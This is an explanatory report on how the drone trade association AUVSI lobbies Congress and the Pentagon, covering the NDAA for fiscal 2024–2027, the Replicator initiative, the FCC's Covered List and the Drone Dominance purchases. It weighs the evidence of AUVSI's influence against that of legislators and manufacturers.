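# AUVSI's lobbying on military drones: the NDAA, the Replicator initiative and the US drone industry

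## What is AUVSI, and how does it lobby on defense?

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), based in Arlington, Virginia, is a US trade association for companies that make or operate uncrewed systems. These are air, ground and sea vehicles with no one aboard, controlled remotely or by software. AUVSI lobbies Congress, the Pentagon and civil regulators. In defense, it wants the armed forces to buy many more uncrewed systems, government agencies to stop using Chinese ones, and the federal government to help US factories expand. US policy has moved a long way in that direction since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It is harder to establish how much AUVSI contributed to the change, because the war, the rivalry with China and manufacturers' own lobbyists all pushed policy the same way.

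### Members, leadership and money

AUVSI dates its work to 1972, according to Know Before You Fly, a drone-education site that carries the association's posts. In a June 2026 press release, AUVSI (2026) said it represents companies and professionals from more than 60 countries who work in defense, civil and commercial markets. State Aviation Journal's *AUVSI Announces New Members of Board of Directors* listed directors in 2022 from the defense and aerospace firms Leidos, Textron Systems and Collins Aerospace, from the robot maker Ghost Robotics, and from Amazon, UPS and BNSF Railway. The same AUVSI staff has to serve parcel carriers, which mostly want Washington's permission to fly, and defense contractors, which want government orders.

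*In conversation*, Donaldson's 2026 profile of AUVSI's president and chief executive, Michael Robbins, traces his path from politics to the industry. At 23 he became chief of staff to Representative John Dingell of Michigan. He later ran government affairs for the Air Line Pilots Association. In 2015 he and the pilots' outgoing president, Lee Moak, co-founded Intrepid, a consulting firm that helps small and medium companies win military contracts. AUVSI became an Intrepid client in 2019. Robbins joined AUVSI under contract in 2020 and took the top job in March 2024. He is also a Navy Reserve officer who serves on the Joint Staff's watch floor in the Pentagon. He credits Dingell with his approach to legislation, which is to start in the middle and move left or right only as far as the votes require.

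AUVSI gets most of its money from membership dues, trade shows and services such as its Green UAS security certification for drones. Its tax returns list most of this income as program services. ProPublica's *Association For Unmanned Vehicle Systems International*, which collects the figures from those returns, shows that program revenue fell from $10.5 million in 2019 to $5.4 million in 2024, when it made up 91 percent of all revenue. AUVSI ran deficits of $3.6 million in 2023 and $2.9 million in 2024, which it could afford because it had booked $16.1 million from a sale of assets in 2022. In April of that year, AUVSI (2022) announced that the North American arm of Messe Düsseldorf, a German trade-show company, would co-host XPONENTIAL, AUVSI's main show. A sale of part of the show would explain both the windfall and the lower income afterwards, but the tax figures do not identify the asset.

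### Authorization and appropriation

Congress funds weapons in two steps, and a trade association can lobby during both. The first is authorization. Every year the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and permits spending on particular programs up to stated amounts. Committee members amend the draft, each chamber passes its own version, negotiators settle the differences and the president signs the result.

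The NDAA authorizes programs but does not fund them. The defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees write a separate bill that provides the money, and they may give a program more than the NDAA authorized, less, or nothing. A clause in the NDAA that requires the Pentagon to buy drones can therefore become law and still produce few drones. Congress also sometimes funds defense through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending law by simple majority. It did so in 2025 with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a large sum for uncrewed vessels.

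Lobbying on the authorization bill is most useful early, while committee staff are still deciding what goes into the draft. McNabb (2024) reported in *AUVSI Urges Congress to Fast-Track Uncrewed Systems for National Defense* that AUVSI sent the House Armed Services Committee written comments on the defense industrial base in September 2024. An association can also give staff draft legislative language, find a member to offer it as an amendment, and write to the negotiators when the House and Senate versions differ. Draft language can matter more than any letter because busy staff may use it nearly word for word, but it leaves the least public record.

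Congressional testimony is publicly recorded. In July 2025, Robbins testified on malicious drones before a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee. The other witnesses included executives from AUVSI member companies, among them DroneUp and D-Fend Solutions (AUVSI, 2025).

Lobbying on appropriations is narrower and usually means asking for a line in a budget. Ocean News' *Time To Bolster The Uncrewed Maritime Systems Industry* describes AUVSI's request for dedicated money for the crews, training and equipment that Navy uncrewed vessels need before they can become programs of record. A program of record is a purchase with its own continuing line in the budget. Companies care about that status because continuing funding gives a manufacturer more reason to build a factory than a one-time purchase of a single batch does.

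### Committees, conferences and Hill Day

AUVSI does much of its defense work through committees of member companies. A copy of its home page lists Steve Boraz, a vice president at the large Pentagon contractor Leidos, as chair of the Defense Advocacy Committee, where members discuss what to ask of the military. Such an arrangement is normal for a trade association, but it means that a position AUVSI presents as the industry's view comes from a committee chaired by an executive of a large incumbent. Startups and incumbents can want different things from a procurement rule.

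AUVSI set up its maritime committee in July 2018, led by Thomas Reynolds of Hydroid, an underwater-robot maker owned by Kongsberg, with Wayne Prender of Textron Systems as vice chair, according to Seapower (2018). In 2025 Reynolds, by then an AUVSI board member and chief strategy officer of the uncrewed-boat maker Seasats, testified for AUVSI before a House transportation panel and said the committee had more than 60 member companies.

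The committee met on October 27, 2025, during a government shutdown. The next day, Robbins gave the keynote at AUVSI Defense, the association's conference for the military side of the industry.

AUVSI takes its members to Congress once a year. At its Hill Day on June 25, 2026, more than 100 company representatives held over 90 meetings with members of Congress and their staff, by AUVSI's own count. Robbins interviewed two Democrats, Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Vindman called for "low-cost, easy to use, attritable drones", where attritable means cheap enough to lose in combat. The meetings were not all about defense, since the agenda also covered flights beyond the operator's line of sight, a civil aviation matter. The count also doesn't show whether any of the meetings changed a bill.

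### What the lobbying filings show

The best public evidence on AUVSI's lobbying comes from the quarterly reports that federal law requires it to file. These list its expenses, the subjects it lobbied on, the agencies it approached and the names of its lobbyists. AUVSI (2026) reported $150,000 in expenses for January to March 2026, compared with $29,250 for the same quarter of 2025 (AUVSI, 2025). For April to June 2026, AUVSI (2026) reported another $150,000, bringing the half-year total to $300,000.

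Some of that increase is real, since AUVSI named two lobbyists in its defense entry in early 2025 and eight by mid-2026. But its tax return suggests that the 2025 figure poorly reflects what the association had been spending. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' returns, lists $883,079 in lobbying and political costs for 2024, about a tenth of AUVSI's spending that year. The outside firms it paid for government affairs work included Cornerstone Government Affairs, which received $177,217, and the Lee Moak Group, which bears the name of Robbins's former business partner and received $161,546. The tax definition of lobbying is broader than the one in the lobbying law and includes state-level work, so the two sets of numbers should not match exactly. Still, four quarters at $29,250 would come to only $117,000. The jump to $150,000 is therefore weak evidence of a fivefold growth in effort.

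These are small sums for the defense industry. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, spent $1.98 million on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation and lobbying. That is 13 times AUVSI's figure for one quarter of 2026. Legis1 also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the US arm of Airbus disclosed $1.24 million, and even Shield AI, a drone company founded only in 2015, disclosed $350,000. If AUVSI has influence out of proportion to its budget, that influence may come from its claim to speak for many companies at once.

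The defense entry for the second quarter of 2026 is long. AUVSI listed these subjects, among others:

- the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 and renewal of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president steer industrial output for national defense
- Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of approved secure drones, and bills against "non-secure" drones
- the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle
- defenses against hostile drones
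- bills on humanoid robots, lidar sensors, magnets and drone cooperation with Taiwan
- foreign military sales and the export rules that govern them.

For the same entry, AUVSI named both chambers of Congress, the White House, the National Security Council, the State Department and the armed services. It mentioned grant money for buying drones in a separate entry on appropriations.

AUVSI did not name Replicator in the defense entries it filed for the third quarter of 2024, the first, third and fourth quarters of 2025, or the first half of 2026. Replicator is the Pentagon's August 2023 initiative to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. AUVSI may still have raised it under a broad heading such as "uncrewed systems issues generally", which it used until late 2025.

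Several of the lobbyists once worked in offices they now lobby. Benjamin Haas was chief of staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. AUVSI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the quarter before Haas first appeared in the filings, lists the bureau as a target of the group's trade lobbying. James Santos was a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and later worked on maritime policy in the Navy's acquisition office. Anitra Keith, who runs AUVSI's maritime lobbying, spent 20 years in the Coast Guard and served as its senior enlisted liaison to the Senate, according to the Marine Technology Society. Others had junior jobs, including Grant Baker, who was a staff assistant to a congressman, and Greyson Orne, who was an intern at the CIA.

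AUVSI's outside lobbyists have more experience with the two committees that matter most, one for authorization and the other for appropriations. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International* lists the lobbyists whom an outside firm registered for AUVSI. Anthony Lazarski had been on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Karyn Richman had worked for the House Appropriations Committee and the White House budget office.

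The filings list the titles of bills but not AUVSI's position on them. For an entry such as "tariffs on Chinese drone imports", only the association's letters and public statements can show whether it wanted the tariffs higher, lower or written differently. The filings also report expenses as a single total. In the fourth quarter of 2025, that total covered 16 subject areas, including agriculture and trucking, with no breakdown, so outsiders cannot work out how much went to defense.

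The lists also don't reliably show what a lobbyist discussed in a given quarter. In April 2025 AUVSI still listed the president's budget for fiscal year 2023, evidently because someone had carried old text forward. Congress had dealt with that budget more than two years before.

Some activity does not appear in the reports. According to ProPublica's notes on the data, an organization with its own lobbyists need not report a quarter in which it spends less than $13,000. State lobbying goes in state registers, and the Ohio Joint Legislative Ethics Committee's *Agents for Association of Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International* lists five people. The reports also do not name the executives who take part in Hill Day, who may be the most persuasive people AUVSI sends.

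### Testing a claim of influence

Trade associations have every reason to claim victories, since members renew their dues partly on the strength of them. When the Pentagon announced its Drone Dominance program, a competitive purchase of several hundred thousand small attack drones, AUVSI applauded it for "working with AUVSI to develop" the plan. A claim of that kind needs three checks:

1. Did AUVSI ask for the measure before Congress or the Pentagon acted, in a letter, testimony or other dated document?
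2. Did Congress or the Pentagon adopt it, in the form that AUVSI wanted and, where it costs money, with an appropriation behind it?
3. Does anyone outside AUVSI, such as a legislator, an official or a reporter, credit the association?

Few claims will pass all three. Congressional staff seldom say publicly who supplied a clause, so AUVSI may have influenced one even if no outside source credits it. If AUVSI made a request early and Congress later granted it, that is decent evidence of influence, though weaker if many companies made the same request.

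Uncrewed vessels show how hard it is to separate AUVSI's influence from that of individual manufacturers. At an April 2026 hearing, a senator complained that the Navy had planned to cancel its small uncrewed boats, and took credit on Congress's behalf for having "to drag the Navy forward" with money from the 2025 reconciliation law (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The senator said "numerous companies" that build the vessels had complained in meetings that the Navy had not told them what it wanted. AUVSI had also been asking for a firmer Navy commitment, and some of those companies may well be members, but in that passage the senator credited the manufacturers.

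Robbins himself points to a larger cause. For years he has wanted a steadier "demand signal", meaning evidence of future orders firm enough for a company to invest in production. He says the Pentagon bought about 4,000 drones in 2024 and more than 30,000 in 2026 by the time Donaldson interviewed him. The profile attributes the steadier demand to the war in Ukraine.

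## What has AUVSI sought in the annual defense bills, and what did it get?

AUVSI has fared well in the annual defense bills since 2023. Congress expanded the restrictions on Chinese drones, extended them to Chinese ground robots, and gave the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology, nearly all the money AUVSI had requested. But on most of these measures, AUVSI joined a campaign that legislators or other groups had already begun, so the results are weaker evidence of its influence than they first appear.

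### The October 2023 letter

In October 2023, AUVSI (2023) published a letter to the members of Congress who write the defense appropriations bills. Negotiators still had to settle the final version for fiscal year 2024, and AUVSI asked for three amounts:

- $50 million for an Autonomy Enterprise Platform, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would use to speed up the development and testing of autonomous systems
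- $142.1 million for the Army's Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle program
- $1 billion for DIU.

None of these figures originated with AUVSI. The $50 million was already in the Senate's bill. The $142.1 million was the president's request, which the House had accepted, and AUVSI wanted negotiators to reverse a $19.6 million cut to it. The $1 billion came from House appropriators, who wanted DIU to build a "hedge portfolio" of uncrewed systems and robotics within three years. On each program, AUVSI in effect backed the chamber that offered more money. This is sensible lobbying, because negotiators can easily accept a figure that one chamber has already defended, but it limits the credit AUVSI can take.

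In the letter, AUVSI also asked Congress to ensure that the Autonomy Enterprise Platform helped small businesses and startups get their technology into programs of record. It argued that using commercial autonomy software for the ground vehicle would lower the Pentagon's costs.

According to Federal Budget IQ's *The Army's Autonomous Systems*, the Army wanted the ground vehicle money for prototypes of a light robotic combat vehicle, hybrid-electric and small enough for military aircraft to carry easily. It requested $32 million more than it had the previous year and hoped to have a first version in service by 2030.

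AUVSI got most of the money it wanted when Congress finished the appropriations in March 2024, nearly six months into the fiscal year. DIU received $946 million, an increase of $842 million, according to MeriTalk. That is about 95 percent of what AUVSI had requested for DIU, and roughly nine times what DIU would have had without the increase. DIU accounted for 84 percent of the money requested in AUVSI's letter.

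The results of the other two requests are unconfirmed. Only the funding tables that accompany the law, which list the enacted amounts, would show whether the Army got its $19.6 million back.

The DIU money passes the first two checks of influence, because AUVSI asked for it in a dated letter and Congress then appropriated nearly the full sum. But a day after AUVSI published its letter, the Silicon Valley Defense Group wrote to both Appropriations Committees on behalf of 63 defense and dual-use organizations, asking them to keep the same $1 billion (DiNardo, 2023, *Defense organizations rally together to urge lawmakers to pass DIU funding*). House appropriators had endorsed the figure before either group wrote. AUVSI may have helped to protect the money in the final negotiations, but its letter doesn't show that Congress would have cut it otherwise.

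### Fiscal year 2024: a ban for every agency

AUVSI's other main success that year concerned Chinese drones. The fiscal 2020 NDAA had barred the Pentagon from buying or operating them. The fiscal 2024 NDAA included the American Security Drone Act, which extended the ban to the rest of the federal government. Agencies had to stop buying drones from covered Chinese companies immediately. Two years later, in December 2025, they also had to stop flying the ones they owned.

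The Act also bars recipients of federal grants from spending that money on the same drones. This extends the ban well beyond federal agencies, because state and local governments buy some of their equipment with federal grants. The Act has exceptions, including some for security work and research, so "all agencies" slightly overstates its reach.

A year later Robbins cited the wider ban as progress, in a statement carried by Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Applauds FY 2025 NDAA Support for Autonomy, Uncrewed Systems*. The proposal had been before Congress for years. Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced a version in 2019, before Robbins joined AUVSI. Congress had also accepted the main argument, that Chinese drones are a security risk, when it wrote the earlier military ban. AUVSI at most helped an existing bill pass.

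### Fiscal year 2025: what AUVSI backed and what it praised

The fiscal 2025 NDAA is a better test, because AUVSI distinguished between the clauses it had supported and those it merely liked. In its statement, AUVSI cited twelve sections of the bill but said it had backed language in only two, Sections 1031 and 1078.

Section 1031 concerns the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a set of common software interfaces for the Navy's uncrewed vessels. The interfaces let the Navy run one company's navigation software on another company's boat, so that it isn't locked into the builder's software for as long as the boat is in service. According to AUVSI, the section requires industry and government to cooperate on the architecture. That gives companies a say in the technical rules that will decide whose products work together. GovCIO Media's *Congress Prioritizes AI, Modernization in Defense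 Funding Bill* confirms that the bill includes requirements for the architecture, but not who asked for them.

Section 1078 extends the approach of the drone bans to ground machines. By AUVSI's account, it orders a study of the Pentagon's use of Chinese-made ground vehicles and robots, and forbids the department to buy or operate ground vehicles from covered foreign companies. The security argument may be right, but AUVSI was also asking Congress to remove a competitor from some of its members' most important market. Ghost Robotics, which had a director on AUVSI's board in 2022, makes four-legged robots for the military and competes with much cheaper Chinese models.

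"Backed" and "supported" could mean that AUVSI drafted a clause, or that it signed a letter in favor of one that a committee had already written. Both sections pass the second check because they became law, but the statement came out after the final text, so it can't show that AUVSI asked for them beforehand.

AUVSI praised Sections 162 and 865, which deal with supply chains, but didn't claim to have backed them. It said Section 162 directs the Pentagon to take Chinese drones apart and assess the supply-chain risk of each component. The Pentagon must also plan how to increase the output of US and allied parts makers and encourage private investment in them. The teardowns would help it decide which Chinese parts to replace first, since drones assembled in the United States can still depend on Chinese motors, batteries or magnets. Section 865 is meant to make the supply chain for drone manufacturing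 more resilient. These measures fit AUVSI's program closely, but they don't themselves commit the Pentagon to buying anything.

The statement also welcomed the bill's authorization of more money than the Pentagon had requested for DIU, the Air Force technology program AFWERX Prime, and autonomy engineering on the Army's next generation of combat vehicles. As with any authorization, the extra money depended on congressional appropriators.

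### From Section 1709 to the Covered List

Section 1709 had the largest effect of any clause in the bill, mostly on the civilian market. It required a national security agency to review drones made by two Chinese manufacturers, Autel Robotics and DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones. If the agency found an unacceptable risk, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to put the companies' equipment on its Covered List.

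A listing matters because almost every drone contains a radio, and a company needs the FCC's authorization to sell a new radio device in the United States. The FCC cannot authorize new equipment on the list. Models it has already authorized can stay on sale, and their owners can keep flying them.

AUVSI wrote in its summary that the FCC would list the companies if a review found them to be a risk. The statute was harsher because it also required the FCC to list them if no agency completed a review within a year. Inaction by the agencies could therefore lead to a ban, and DJI spent much of 2025 asking officials to start the review.

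On December 22, 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC added DJI and Autel to the list. It also went much further than Section 1709 required. Acting on a finding by national security officials, it listed all foreign-made drones, along with critical components such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. A new French or Japanese drone now faced the same barrier as a new Chinese one, unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security told the FCC that it posed no national security risk.

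Know Before You Fly published the opening of Robbins's response, in which AUVSI applauded the FCC for listing DJI and Autel and for "fulfilling the will of Congress". That is accurate for those two companies, but Section 1709 did not tell the FCC to list manufacturers from allied countries.

The wider scope is hard to reconcile with AUVSI's December 2024 promise to seek a level playing field for "U.S. and allied drone and component manufacturers". Some of AUVSI's foreign members also sell drones or parts in the United States. The decision left allied companies to seek an exemption, move production to the United States, or keep selling their older models. It also created a problem for US manufacturers that import components.

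In January 2026 the FCC narrowed the decision. It exempted drones and components on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, and those with enough US content to count as domestic under federal purchasing rules. The exemptions were to run until January 1, 2027. Allied companies could re-enter the market, but through a Pentagon approval process that many civilian drone makers had never needed.

Section 1709 is weak evidence of AUVSI's influence. Its clearest predecessor is the Countering CCP Drones Act, a bill by Representative Elise Stefanik of New York that the House passed in September 2024. When the final NDAA came out that December, a rival association, the United States National Drone Association, commended Stefanik, Senator Scott and the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees (USNDA, 2024). AUVSI got the restrictions it wanted on the two Chinese companies, but Stefanik and Scott, who have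 long public records on the subject, have a better claim to credit for the clause. The global listing came from the executive branch and disregarded the distinction AUVSI had drawn a year earlier between Chinese and allied suppliers.

### Fiscal year 2026: powers to stop drones

In the fiscal 2026 bill, AUVSI's most visible cause was defense against hostile drones inside the United States. Until then, only a few federal departments had clear legal authority to disable a drone in flight. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so damaging one can be a crime, and communications law forbids jamming its radio link. Police who saw a suspicious drone over a stadium could search for the pilot, but disabling the drone might have been illegal.

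The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress put into the NDAA, allows trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies to act directly against threatening drones for the first time (C-UAS Hub, *NDAA expands C-UAS authorities for state and local law enforcement*). Permitted methods include jamming a drone's signal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

AUVSI had made its case in July 2025, when Robbins testified at a House hearing on how drone warfare abroad was changing the threat at home. According to AUVSI, he urged Congress to act quickly against malicious drones and to adequately support the people who protect US airspace. The other witnesses show why the issue appealed to the association. D-Fend Solutions sells equipment that takes control of hostile drones, and the Act gave it many new potential customers. DroneUp, known for drone deliveries, instead needs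 the public to trust drones and police to be able to tell a delivery from an attack before they start jamming.

Robbins testified five months before the Act became law, and Congress did broadly what he had asked. But Holland & Knight attributes the Act largely to more than 30 governors, who wrote to congressional leaders in September 2025. AUVSI testified two months before they wrote, but governors run many of the agencies that wanted the powers, and they can press their own states' delegations in a way that a trade association cannot. AUVSI was an early supporter in a broad coalition. Another trade group, the Security Industry Association, also supported the counter-drone language, as SecurityInfoWatch's *SIA Applauds Inclusion of Counter-UAS Language in 2026 NDAA* (2025) reported.

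The bill also addressed production in Section 914, which concerned a working group on the industrial base for small drones. Such a group could help manufacturers by coordinating offices that buy similar aircraft and identifying where suppliers are lacking, but it would not buy drones itself.

### Fiscal year 2027: more drones, and an unfinished bill

AUVSI lobbied on the fiscal 2027 NDAA but did not say in its filings what it wanted from the bill. The drone provisions therefore show how far Congress has moved toward the industry's general position, but they are not yet evidence that AUVSI got something it specifically requested.

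McNabb (2026), in *House FY27 NDAA Signals Drones Have Become Core Military Infrastructure*, describes a change in what the House Armed Services Committee was trying to do. Earlier bills mostly concerned which drones to buy and from whom. The 2027 version would have the Pentagon:

- establish a common operating system for small drones
- create dedicated corridors for testing and training
- plan experimental reconnaissance and security units built around drones, under Section 253
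- include drones and counter-drone defense in initial training and officer education
- write formal doctrine for autonomous systems and formations.

The committee also asked for strategies to maintain drone fleets, and for a study of using large, low-cost, attritable drones to carry supplies in contested areas. These requests may be worth more to a manufacturer than a single large purchase, because once the Army has units, courses and doctrine that depend on drones, it has to keep replacing them. But the common operating system could divide AUVSI's members, since it would help companies that sell software for many kinds of drones and could hurt those that rely on keeping customers in a closed system.

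The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version puts more emphasis on hardware. The bill authorizes an increase of more than $1 billion for uncrewed vessels and requires a roadmap for mass-producing munitions for small drones. It would also let the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The increase for vessels fits AUVSI's earlier request for dedicated funding, but individual boat builders had also pressed the Navy and Congress, so it is again hard to tell who deserves credit.

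Some provisions in the Senate version are less favorable to the industry. Contractors would have to submit plans to invest in more production capacity or face limits on payments to shareholders. They would also have to justify restrictions on technical data that the military needs to repair its own equipment. Both rules would burden large, established contractors most. Smaller companies would get grants to help pay for the cybersecurity certification that the Pentagon requires. The committee also wants to put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and testing and a list of prohibited uses. This would give manufacturers a more stable rule, but the Pentagon could no longer relax it without Congress.

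The bill then ran into disputes that had little to do with drones. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason a week earlier. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the NDAA to the Senate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later described the NDAA as "almost done".

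The funding was less settled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's spending bill, describes significant investment in drones and counter-drone technology within a total of nearly $1.1 trillion. The total includes about $69 billion that the administration had first requested as one-time mandatory spending and the committee moved into the regular bill. On November 23, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Congress still had to agree on the appropriations. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said there was no time left for another reconciliation bill and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion. If he is right, drone programs will compete for a smaller budget than the committee proposed.

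## What did AUVSI want from Replicator, and what came of it?

AUVSI wanted Replicator to become a lasting way for the Pentagon to buy uncrewed systems in large numbers. Replicator aimed to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. The Pentagon then moved the work to another office. The large orders came later, through the Drone Dominance program. The Pentagon consulted the industry on that program, but there is little evidence of what AUVSI itself changed.

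### A deadline without a program

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, at an industry conference in Washington. She said China's biggest advantage was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people". According to TWZ (2023), the United States would create its own mass from attritable systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" instead of matching China ship for ship. It would also keep its large, expensive weapons. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of the attritable systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. They had to keep working when their communications were weak or jammed, which requires some autonomy.

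Soon afterwards, Hicks said that Replicator was not a new program of record and needed no new money in the fiscal 2024 budget, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program*. The armed services were already developing suitable systems, and Replicator would help them buy those systems faster. Hicks expected the military to use each system for three to five years before replacing it, compared with 30 to 50 years for a ship or aircraft.

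Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, described how Replicator worked at an August 2025 event, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). The services ran the purchases, the regional commands worked out how to use the systems, and the Pentagon's research office led the testing. DIU helped the services buy commercial technology and pushed everyone to move faster. Kumar argued that if DIU had done everything itself, the rest of the department would have learned nothing. The first money came from existing programs that would not spend all their funds that year, and the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move it. The event's moderator put Replicator's funding at roughly half a billion dollars a year.

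This design let Hicks start quickly, but because Replicator relied on money from other programs and had an end date, it gave manufacturers little assurance about what would happen afterward.

### What AUVSI asked for

The day Hicks announced Replicator, Robbins, then AUVSI's chief advocacy officer, endorsed its goals and urged the Pentagon to invest in products with both commercial and military uses (AUVSI, 2023). In the same statement, AUVSI mentioned its work with DIU on drone cybersecurity, which the two had announced in September 2022, but did not claim to have helped design Replicator. AUVSI soon used the initiative in its lobbying. When it publicized its October 2023 letter on appropriations, it called its requests timely because of Replicator.

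AUVSI set out what it wanted in its September 2024 comments to the House Armed Services Committee. Robbins complained of a "say-do gap" at the Pentagon, where leaders praised autonomous systems but did not buy enough of them. Unpredictable budgets and irregular orders, he argued, kept companies from expanding production and would drive some of them to other markets. According to McNabb, AUVSI made three recommendations:

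- Congress should provide more money, and the Pentagon should use it to place large orders.
- The Navy should bring uncrewed vessels into its fleet.
- The Pentagon should turn Replicator into a permanent, faster way of buying.

Robbins repeated the first and third requests in *Scaling Autonomy for U.S. Defense*, a late 2024 column in Inside Unmanned Systems. He added that some of the large orders could be used to arm allies. He also noted that four AUVSI members, Skydio, Shield AI, Applied Intuition and Saildrone, had testified at a House hearing in Silicon Valley that September. Congress was therefore hearing much the same case from individual companies.

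In the same letter, Robbins said Replicator had "created a demand signal", which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about irregular orders. DIU's own director was less generous, telling a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the industry needed a "significant and consistent demand signal that does not exist today" (Beck, 2025, *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS*).

### Hundreds instead of thousands

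The Pentagon announced Replicator's systems in two main rounds. The first included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then crashes into a target. The second, in November 2024, added two reconnaissance drones for the Army, another loitering munition for the Marines, and the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a modular design meant to make long-range strikes cheaper (U.S. Department of Defense, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, 2024). Some maritime systems and long-range weapons remained classified. The Pentagon was also buying software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles.

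More than 30 companies won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry. Incumbents also benefited. Leidos Dynetics, a subsidiary of Leidos, was one of the four companies building prototypes of the Enterprise Test Vehicle. A Leidos vice president chairs AUVSI's Defense Advocacy Committee.

The number of systems delivered is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), but seems to have been in the hundreds by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who directed this first phase of Replicator and left in mid-2025, said at the Brookings event that the team had delivered hundreds and put thousands more on contract, which he counted as "mission accomplished". Several current and former officials also suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that the number was in the hundreds, and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to Responsible Statecraft.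 Replicator missed its goal, because Hicks had promised to field thousands and systems on contract don't count as fielded.

Official statements made the result sound better. Beck wrote in May 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used almost the same words in testimony a month later. Their wording doesn't show how many systems had arrived. Beck also gave the launch date as August 2024, a year after the actual launch. On a 24-month schedule, that would put the deadline in August 2026, but Beck had written in the previous sentence that the systems were due "by this summer".

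The Wall Street Journal blamed technical failures and purchasing mistakes, DroneXL (2025) reported. Some systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could coordinate many drones from different companies in an attack. Kumar gave a kinder explanation, that DIU wanted to bring in new manufacturers and so knowingly bet on some new systems that might not be ready within two years. Both accounts may be right. The software trouble is the more worrying part, because thousands of drones are of limited use if each one needs its own pilot.

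AUVSI's request for uncrewed vessels fared better. Allen, who ran Replicator, expects its work with the Navy to be its most important result, and thinks the Navy will probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. But he also said the Navy wanted such a fleet before Replicator began, so AUVSI's letter is unlikely to be the reason for it.

### Drone Dominance

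By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organization under Special Operations Command. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's March 2026 hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, the group then handled larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while Drone Dominance bought small attack drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera.

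The Pentagon launched Drone Dominance in December 2025. It has four rounds, each built around a test event called a Gauntlet. Soldiers and Marines fly the competing drones on mock missions and score them, and the best companies get fixed-price orders. The Pentagon published the planned quantities and prices in advance, so companies know what winning is worth. It pays only on delivery, so companies must fund development and manufacturing themselves until then.

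The program shifts from many small orders to a few large ones. The table uses the official plan from *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025), with totals and averages calculated from it.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Drones ordered | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Price per drone | $5,000 | $2,300 |
| Total cost | $150 million | $345 million |
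| Companies | 12 | 5 |
| Average order per company | 2,500 drones | 30,000 drones |
| Average revenue per company | $12.5 million | $69 million |

The Pentagon planned to buy about 340,000 drones across all four rounds for $1 billion, a budget it later gave as $1.1 billion. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that Travis Metz, who runs the program, expects only three or four large producers of this type of drone to remain in the end. This is awkward for AUVSI, because the program it applauds is meant to leave most of the competing companies without orders.

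Deliveries have been late. In the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia, 25 companies flew about 800 sorties, and 11 won orders. The winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On August 25, more than five months after the competition, the program's public tracker showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 percent, had been delivered, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). That is 45 percent of the 30,000 that the Pentagon had planned to receive by July. Only three companies had delivered their full orders, and the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any of the drones from one of them.

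Roblin thinks the most likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the NDAA's restrictions on Chinese components. AUVSI has campaigned both for large orders and for excluding Chinese equipment, and for now the exclusion is slowing the orders. The shortage could worsen before it eases. Metz said at an AUVSI webinar that the first round had allowed some Chinese components, but that the Pentagon did not intend to buy drones with Chinese motors or batteries in the second.

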